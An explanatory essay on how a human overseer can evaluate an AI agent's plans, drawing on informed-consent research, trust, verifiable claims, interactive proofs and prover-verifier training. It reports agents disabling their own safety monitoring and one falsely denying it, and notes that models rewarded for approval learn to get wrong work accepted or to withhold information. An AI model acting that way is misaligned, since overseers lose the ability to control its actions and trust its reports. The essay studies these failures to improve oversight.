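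Bayes' rule measures how much information an approval carries. If an overseer approves a share $g$ of the good plans and a share $b$ of the bad ones, a yes multiplies the odds that a plan is good by $g/b$. Suppose 75% of the agent's plans are good (odds of 3 to 1), and the overseer approves 97% of the good ones and 86.4% of the bad ones, the share of testers who failed to refuse the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. A yes then raises the probability that the plan is good from 75% to 77%, while a no lowers it to 40%. The agent therefore learns far more from one of this overseer's rare refusals than from an approval. Understanding the plan would help the overseer tell good from bad, but so would knowing a single relevant fact, such as that the city has already dug up its lead pipes.

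Responsibility is easy to assign unfairly. If lead got into the water, the city could blame the manager for signing, even if the manager had no way to judge the plan. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

It is also hard to hold someone responsible for a decision if nobody knows why they made it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives an example from Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box on a form when a risk score recommended an alternative punishment for a nonviolent offender. They could follow the recommendation or ignore it without giving a reason. A 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than they gave white defendants. A human had decided every case, but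 no one had to record the reasons for any sentence. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study can't show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since people can invent them afterwards.

### The case for understanding

Some people hold that approval is meaningless without understanding. Medicine has the most experience with this view, because researchers must ask for consent from laypeople who can't evaluate the treatments. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires anyone who takes part in an experiment to have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension". In *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Millum and Bromwich describe the standard view as holding that researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the participant understands them.

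The best argument for requiring understanding is that people need information to protect their interests and act on their values. Someone who hears about a risk but doesn't understand it is no better able to do so than someone who never heard of it. By this standard, a manager who gives approval without understanding that lead may enter the water hasn't made a decision about lead.

Few people meet the standard in full. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had been asked to join a trial, or of their parents or guardians:

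| What they understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The trial had risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one specific risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| Chance would decide which treatment they got (randomisation) | 52.1% |

The results varied widely between studies, so the averages are rough, but Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. Participants also did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words, so multiple-choice questions may overstate how much they understood.

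Participants often don't notice what they have missed. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes an Argentine study in which 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) reports a Romanian survey of 275 adults in which those willing to sign a consent form understood it no better than those who weren't. The procedure was imaginary and most participants understood it well, so the survey was a weak test. Still, it suggests that an agent can't treat approval as evidence that the overseer has understood the report.

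The people who ask for consent rarely find out whether participants understood what they were told. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly by asking if there were any questions. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, nobody confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them.

### What improves understanding

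*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 ways of improving participants' understanding, all tested in randomised trials. Rewritten consent forms raised understanding scores by 1.73 standard deviations on average, and longer discussions by 0.53. Videos and computer presentations raised them by 0.30, which could have been chance. Only 41% of the rewritten forms produced a significant improvement, so they are less dependable than their average suggests. In one trial with 230 cancer patients, a phone call from a nurse raised average scores from 66% to 83%. In another, volunteers who repeated a quiz until they got it right improved from 69% to 89%, though some may have learned the answers without understanding the ideas behind them.

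Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, tested length and wording. They gave 334 US adults one of three forms for the same stroke trial. The long one was the form that a drug company had really used. The other two had simpler words, shorter sentences and tables:

| Form | Words | Questions answered correctly | Named the most common risk |
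|---|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| **Medium** | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| **Short** | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% |

The medium and short forms had similar reading levels, so the extra detail in the medium one probably helped. An agent that writes very short reports may therefore leave out detail that would help its overseer. Of the people who read the long form, 93% felt well informed, although they got a third of the answers wrong. The participants were not patients and had no one to ask, so the differences might shrink in a real clinic.

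*The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a review of 14 studies which found that people tend to consent less often when they get more information and more time to reflect. An agent that learned from approvals alone would therefore have a reason to tell its overseer less.

### What must be told and what must be understood

If consent required full understanding, a large share of medical research would lack valid consent. Millum and Bromwich argue that the standard view wrongly derives the duty to disclose from the need to understand. They compare two cases in which a drug has risks A, B, C and D. In both, a researcher tells a participant about A and B and says that there may be unknown risks, and the participant understands this and agrees.

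- **Case 1.** The researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody could have been expected to know more.
- **Case 2.** The researcher also knows about C and keeps quiet about it.

The consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second. But the participant understands the same things in both, so a lack of understanding can't be what makes the second consent invalid. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the researcher in Case 2 has exercised illegitimate control over the participant, and that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent this. Researchers must therefore disclose what they know if they have reason to think it is relevant and the participant would reasonably expect to hear it.

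What the participant must understand is much less:

1. that they are giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what they are consenting to.

Washington's switch to chloramine resembles Case 1 if, as the aqueduct's manager said, nobody there knew about the lead. If an agent knows about the lead and doesn't mention it, the manager is in Case 2. In Case 1, the approval is valid and authorises the switch, but it doesn't protect anyone from lead because it adds no information.

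The duty to disclose is demanding for an agent that knows thousands of relevant facts. The condition about reasonable expectations limits what the agent must disclose, since a manager would expect to hear about lead in the water but not about each form of lead in the scale. Chwang's *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* proposes a simpler rule, that the person asking must disclose what the other needs to know to decide. This rule is close to the earlier measure of a message's value, but it again bases disclosure on the decision-maker's needs, and Millum and Bromwich reject those needs as an explanation of the two cases.

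Even their short list is not always met. In a nutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia, 26.3% of participants knew it was research and 27% knew they could withdraw, according to *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*. This is more serious than confusion about randomisation, because people who don't know they can say no haven't really given permission.

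The third item on the list also limits what an approval covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to an act under a certain description. A patient who agrees to an examination hasn't agreed to everything a doctor might do in the same room. Software agents can misjudge what an instruction permits. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. The people who gave those instructions probably weren't thinking about monitoring.

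One of the two agents then falsely denied what it had done, so it was not honest. But an honest agent could also misjudge what an instruction permits, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. A decision report can reduce the risk by stating what approval does and doesn't allow. For example, the manager's approval starts only the pipe study. The agent must then ask again before taking any step outside that description, which takes more of the overseer's attention.

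### The case for trust

Another view is that an overseer doesn't need to understand a plan if they have good reason to trust whoever proposes it. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done or checked all the work. If knowing a result required having the evidence for it, perhaps nobody would know what the paper had found. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reasons to believe something because they have good reasons to think someone else has the evidence. A layperson who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with worse beliefs.

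The philosopher Onora O'Neill added in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. People place trust well when they have evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill argues that patients can give genuine consent without complete information. They need a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and a way to withdraw consent. The city manager could have all three if the agent attached the chemistry to its report and asked again before the switch.

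But trust in the agent can't add information about a particular plan. A manager who trusts the agent completely approves all its plans, good or bad, so $g$ and $b$ are both 1 and approval doesn't change the odds that a plan is good. The manager's trust could still help the city choose between two agents. If the manager asks an independent engineer about each plan and follows the answer, approval does add information, because it depends on what the engineer found.

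It is also hard to know whom to trust. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reports Elijah Millgram's argument that fields have become so specialised that even an expert in one can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. If so, the manager needs evidence of the agent's competence beyond how expert it sounds.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

O'Neill warned that making experts explain themselves to keep them honest can work against trust. As Nguyen recounts in an interview with the Prindle Institute, experts have reasons that outsiders can't quickly grasp, so a constant demand for explanations tempts them to make up simpler reasons.

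Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that experts who are unwilling or unable to deceive the public may act only on reasons the public can follow. Nguyen considers this worse than deception, because the demand for explanations then stops experts from using the specialized understanding that the public wanted them for.

This applies to an honest agent, which by definition won't make up a justification. The manager can follow the case against by-products far more easily than the case for studying the pipes. If the agent could act only on reasons the manager easily understood, it might drop the study and recommend switching at once. Its report would be clear and truthful, but the plan would be worse, and the manager couldn't know that the agent had once had a better one.

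Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, and is pointing out a drawback of transparency rather than defending secrecy. Explaining too little can also do serious harm. Moore (2018), responding to Stephen John, another critic of transparency, cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. The doctors gave reasons, such as a fear of suicide, for which they had no good evidence. Moore argues that experts often distrust laypeople. An agent that decided for itself what the manager could cope with might make the same mistake.

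The kind of transparency people demand also matters. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* distinguishes several kinds and argues that each can backfire in its own way. Nguyen's argument is about the demand for reasons, which puts pressure on an agent to think in simple terms. An agent that publishes its forecasts, and later how they turned out, is not under similar pressure.

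In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that explaining government algorithms through counterfactuals or opening them to inspection leaves citizens dependent on experts, though both are meant to empower them. Pamuk wants explanations designed for public scrutiny instead. For the manager, the agent could explain its goals and trade-offs, such as how much lead risk it accepts to reduce by-products, and leave the chemistry to people who can examine it.

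Designers can weaken the pressure that Nguyen describes by letting the agent choose its plan before considering how to explain it. This works only if a failed explanation doesn't count against the agent. An agent that learns from approvals will gradually come to prefer plans that are easy to explain, even if nobody tells it to.

### The case for testable claims

A demand for testable claims avoids part of this problem, because the overseer can approve a plan on the strength of claims that someone has checked, without following the agent's reasoning. Lumbroso applies the idea to the reasons themselves and distinguishes three qualities that a reason can have:

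- A **legible** reason is one that another person can read: "Add orthophosphate, because it coats the lead pipes."
- A **contestable** reason also states what would overturn it: "If the city has no lead pipes left, it doesn't need orthophosphate."
- A **verifiable** reason is one that someone can check against what the agent actually does.

Whether a reason is legible, contestable or verifiable can depend on who receives it. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app and tested whether it did what its users needed, but couldn't judge the code. The reasons for technical choices were therefore legible and contestable to Lumbroso, but only someone with the right skills could verify them. The paper's examples of work with AI, including this one, are illustrations reported by one person, with no comparison to a different way of working.

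Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone differently, in a form a third party can test. Without one, nobody can tell a decision from a rubber stamp, which Lumbroso defines as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. The rule applies to overseers as well as agents. A manager who writes "approved, unless the study finds no lead pipes" has recorded what the approval depended on.

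Such a condition is meant to give a circumstance that would change the decision, but people easily write something else. Lumbroso checked ten from real projects, and all ten instead gave the cost of being wrong, such as a week of extra work. That cost may be useful to know, but the manager can't tell from it when to reconsider.

An agent could also state a condition that played no part in its choice, so Lumbroso proposes a reconstruction test. For the water example, it would run as follows:

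1. A reader who took no part in the decision sees only the agent's record of it. The reader predicts what the agent would recommend if the city had no lead pipes, and also if the water utility had a new logo.
2. The tester gives the same model the original task again, without the record, once unchanged and once with each change.
3. The tester compares the model's choices with the reader's predictions.

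A reader of the record should expect the advice to change because of the missing lead pipes but not because of the logo. If the agent still recommends orthophosphate for a city without lead pipes, the condition it stated may not have affected its decision. If the logo changes the advice, the agent may have had a reason it didn't record, or its answers may be unstable. Either result calls for investigation, because the model may also have lacked some of the original context.

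The test resembles the earlier check in which researchers added a missing fact to see whether a model's stated reason was real. It adds the outside reader, whose predictions show whether people can learn anything from the record about how the agent decides. The test suits occasional audits better than everyday decisions, and Lumbroso hasn't yet run it on any case.

Passing the test wouldn't show that the agent was right. In 2000, an agent that trusted the federal lead rule could have recommended chloramine on the condition that the city controlled the water's pH. It could have passed by changing its advice, exactly as expected from its record, whenever a tester removed the pH control. The chloramine would still have dissolved the lead. Someone would have had to test the water on the city's own pipes to catch that mistake.

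## Checking a claim without following the reasoning

A manager who has never heard of oxidation can still test the claim that chloramine releases lead from the city's old pipes. The manager can compare the lead in two samples of water from those pipes, one treated with chlorine and the other with chloramine. The claim is checkable because an overseer can test it without following the reasoning that produced it. Computer scientists have worked out how much a weak checker can learn from such tests and what the tests require.

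### Freivalds's test

The textbook way to multiply two square tables of numbers, or matrices, with n rows each takes n³ multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is a billion. Suppose a powerful computer is given matrices A and B, returns a matrix C, and claims that AB = C. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without redoing the work:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list $r$ of zeros and ones.
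2. Multiply B by $r$, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by $r$.
4. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they agree, C passes.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so one trial takes about three million.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero, say $d_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. C can pass only if

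$$d_{i1}r_1 + d_{i2}r_2 + \dots + d_{in}r_n = 0$$

If we toss the coin for $r_j$ last, the sum of the other terms is already fixed. Because $d_{ij}$ isn't zero, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ can bring the total to zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

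The last entry of C should be 50. With $r$ = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so it rejects C. The answers also differ with (1, 1) but agree with (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the test catches this error exactly half the time.

A wrong C passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The guarantee holds even if only one of the million entries is wrong, and even if someone chose the error to escape detection. But the checker has to toss the coins after receiving C, because anyone who knew that $r$ would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being detected.

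### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's test takes one message from the powerful side, whereas in an interactive proof a weak verifier questions a powerful prover over several rounds. An interactive proof must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with a small probability.

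In a standard illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls look identical to the verifier. The verifier holds them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the prover whether they swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess. After 20 right answers in a row, the verifier can be almost certain that the colours differ, but still doesn't know what red looks like or what makes the claim true.

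*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person questioning a language model. In its example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement in advance, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, then picks some at random and checks them against the records.

Such spot checks are much weaker than Freivalds's test. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 598 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, so going through the whole list would be quicker. If the schedule broke a tenth of the requirements, 29 checks would be enough. Freivalds's test does better because every trial combines all the columns, so a single error has at least an even chance of showing up in each trial.

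Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. Suppose a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass half the time, and the person performs each check correctly with a probability of 0.9. In the worst case, a false claim then passes each check with a probability of 0.55, and reducing its chance of passing every check to below one in a million takes 24 checks instead of 20. Mistakes affect true claims more, so more checking is not always better when a tired person does it. If every mistake looks like a failed check, and one failure means rejection, a true claim passes all 24 checks only 8% of the time. An overseer who accepts a 5% risk of being fooled needs only six checks, and a true claim then passes them all at least 53% of the time.

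Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only with a second language model in place of the human. The answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### A counterexample that took minutes to check

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematics faster than mathematicians could study it, which made the difference between checking and understanding matter in practice. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output.

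On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can work with fractions can confirm that the two points give the same output, and calculating the determinant is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry has the same date as the announcement.

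Finding the map was harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Tao's post, published a day after the announcement, also gives a reason why the map works. The map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. But Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. People were certain of the result before they had even this partial explanation.

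The check was this easy because one counterexample can refute a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, no single map could have shown it, and mathematicians would have needed a proof.

### What the computer cannot check

Proof assistants can also check long proofs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45% came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

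Lean checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement. A human still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

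People would notice this mistake when they could not prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the statement applied only when n is both at least 3 and less than 3, it would cover no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later reported that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the Lean code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

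Just reading the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean experts, supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

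An overseer who relies on a proof still has to check that it proves what they meant to ask. Suppose a manager asks an agent for proof that a city's water will "meet the federal lead standard". A city meets that standard even if a tenth of the sampled homes are above 15 micrograms per litre. If the manager meant that no home should be above that level, even a perfect check of the proof would falsely reassure them.

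### Whether conviction is enough

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted in September, argues that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could destroy this process.

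Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standards for understanding and valid proof have always changed. No individual could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, even though people wrote all of it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs and asked users of Lean, a proof assistant, to check it. They verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

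The medallists' argument applies less to the city manager, who wants safe water, not a theory of lead scale. But a check settles only the question it tests. Tao's account of the three factors could help a mathematician look for similar maps, while the calculation that the determinant is −2 could not. Likewise, a manager who knows only that the plan passed its test can't tell whether it would still pass if the water's pH changed. So whether a successful check is enough for approval depends partly on how many later decisions rest on it.

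### Training models to write checkable answers

An agent's claims are useful to a weak checker only if the agent presents them in a form the checker can test. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to do this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first used ordinary training, rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

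The researchers trained two models against each other in rounds. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

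People given 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been at the start, and many more of them were correct. But the prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

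Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and also when the two were equal, although better settings might have helped. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover eventually produced mostly wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Training an agent on approvals could likewise teach it to get wrong work approved.

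Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, followed up a suggestion in the OpenAI paper by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in a similar way to OpenAI's. This resembles the earlier proposal to let an agent choose its plan before it considers how to explain it. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

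Both studies relied on problems with known answers, which the city's decision doesn't have. Both also assume that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this for difficult mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. A model that marked every step as correct would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have recognised some of their errors, though not necessarily most of them.

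### When an explanation helps

Researchers had hoped that explaining an AI system's advice would help people and the system make better decisions together than either could alone. In most experiments this didn't happen, and explanations often made people accept wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the advice. An accurate account of how the system reached its answer doesn't do this by itself.

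If an AI says that there is a way through a maze, a person can't tell whether that is true without solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. By contrast, an AI that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. Those words aren't enough to check the judgment, because they can all be positive even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

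Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies:

| | Team did better than either alone | Team did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allowed verification** | 5 | 0 |
| **Explanation did not** | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, even when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

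The pattern rests on only five tasks, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were available. The tasks also differed in other ways. Tracing a path or finding a birthplace in a trusted text is easier than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with or without an explanation. In some of the harder tasks, the outcome depends partly on chance, so no explanation could fully verify a prediction.

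Even for the maze, checking a path can confirm only that a solution exists. A path that runs into a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but not that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them isn't enough. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a manager who sees evidence that orthophosphate works still doesn't know whether it is better than replacing the pipes.

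### Sorting the claims about the water

The agent could sort the claims in its report by when someone can test them:

| Claim | When someone can test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramine forms fewer by-products in this city's water | Before the switch | Treat water samples both ways in a laboratory |
| The city still has lead pipes | Before | Dig at randomly chosen addresses |
| Chloramine releases lead from these pipes, and orthophosphate prevents it | Before | Run a pipe-loop trial |
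| Lead at the taps will stay below the federal level for years | Only afterwards | Sample water in homes |
| Fewer people will fall ill because of by-products | Only afterwards, if ever | Follow people's health for decades |
| Fewer by-products are worth a small remaining risk of lead | Never, because it is a judgement of value | The manager decides |

In a pipe-loop trial, the utility pumps water through old pipes in a test rig. The first loop could carry water with chlorine, the second water with chloramine, and the third water with chloramine and orthophosphate. If lead rises in the second loop but not in the third, the manager has good evidence for the agent's main argument without learning any of the eight ideas behind it. The trial could also have exposed the mistaken assumption in the federal rule, because the result depends on the pipes, not on anyone's theory.

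Someone still has to make sure that the trial tests the right thing. If a tenth of the city's pipes have an unusual scale that dissolves easily, a random sample of five pipes will include none of them 59% of the time. A trial of a few weeks could also miss a slow change. Before the trial starts, the manager should therefore ask an independent engineer to choose the pipes, the length of the trial and the lead level that counts as a failure. Otherwise the agent could pick a lenient test, as in the persuasion example.

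The city can partly test some of the later claims early by switching one district first and sampling its taps. This exposes fewer people if the forecast is wrong, but still exposes some. The manager can't wait for proof of the health benefits, and even decades of records might not separate the effect of by-products from other causes of illness.

Claims that sound factual often contain value judgements. "Chloramine with orthophosphate is safe" combines a forecast of how much lead will reach the taps with a judgement about how much is acceptable. The agent should state the two separately, so that the engineer can test the forecast and the manager can decide how much lead is acceptable.

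### Where checks run out

The table covers only claims the agent made. By recommending the switch, the agent also implied that it knew of no worse danger than lead, and no pipe-loop trial can confirm that. The engineer measures lead because somebody thought of it, and even a test for every other contaminant would miss damage to something nobody thought to measure, just as no short proof can show that a picture contains no hidden message. The manager can ask what else the agent considered, but whether to believe the list is complete depends on how far the manager can trust the agent's judgment.

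## Judging an expert whose work one cannot check

Suppose the city manager asks a second adviser whether the agent's list of dangers is complete. The second adviser says the agent has missed one, the agent replies that this danger is negligible, and the manager can't follow the chemistry of either. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to believe one expert over the other, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

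1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what other experts think of the two, including through degrees and licences;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

Hardwig defended relying on experts but called this trust blind. Goldman replied that a person can lack an expert's reasons and still have reason to think the expert's reasons are good.

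Later philosophers disagree about how far the list helps. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople shouldn't try to settle the question themselves. But it argues that judging the experts won't reliably give them better-justified beliefs either, because using Goldman's criteria well takes expertise. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts the experts too, citing evidence that they are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices.

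*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that AI can be a source worth trusting whether or not it counts as an expert. The manager does not have to decide whether AI is an expert, because even a scientific instrument must be tested to find out how often it is right.

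### Five copies of one adviser

Counting the experts on each side looks like the easiest method. Goldman's objection is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If expert X believes a claim H, the agreement of a second expert Y adds evidence only if

$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

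A follower who always agrees with a guru will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of a follower who repeats the guru's view only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right.

Whether advisers judge independently matters more for AI than for people, because anyone can run the same model many times. Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the manager starts at even odds. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%, and five independent ones would raise it to 99.9%. But suppose the second adviser is a copy that repeats the first one's answer nine times in ten and otherwise judges independently. After the first adviser endorses a claim, the copy agrees 98% of the time if the claim is true and 92% of the time if it is false,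 so its agreement raises the probability only from 80% to 81%.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add something. They can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as running their own experiment, or they can examine the first expert's reasons and consider objections the first expert missed. A copy of the agent could try to examine the agent's reasons, but it will probably have many of the same blind spots.

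*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels drawn from five different models. The panels read a debate about a scientific topic and then discussed which side was right. The researchers had instructed about half the members to start from a false belief. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the copies' accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a fall small enough to be chance. When outnumbered, the copies gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one, whereas members of the mixed panels gave up a wrong answer more often. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

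Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. In the exam study described earlier, language models' difficulty ratings agreed more with each other than with students' results.

Goldman treats degrees and licences as another form of agreement, because they show that established experts found the candidate's knowledge sound. An AI system can pass the same exams but may lack the abilities that a person who passes them usually has. GPT-5, for example, did very well on the exams in that study but was poor at judging which questions students would find hard. An independent engineer's opinion of the agent is more useful, provided the engineer has tested the agent on problems like the city's.

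### What an expert stands to gain

A layperson can often find out who pays an expert more easily than whether the expert is right. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a layperson to notice, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

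Economists have studied what experts do when they profit from their own advice. A credence good is something a buyer cannot judge even after buying it, such as a repair or a medical treatment. As *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines the term, buyers can see how well off they end up but not whether they got what they needed. If the city adds orthophosphate and the lead stays low, the manager won't know whether it would have stayed low anyway. A dishonest seller can exploit this through overtreatment (doing more than the buyer needs), undertreatment (doing too little) or overcharging (billing for work not done).

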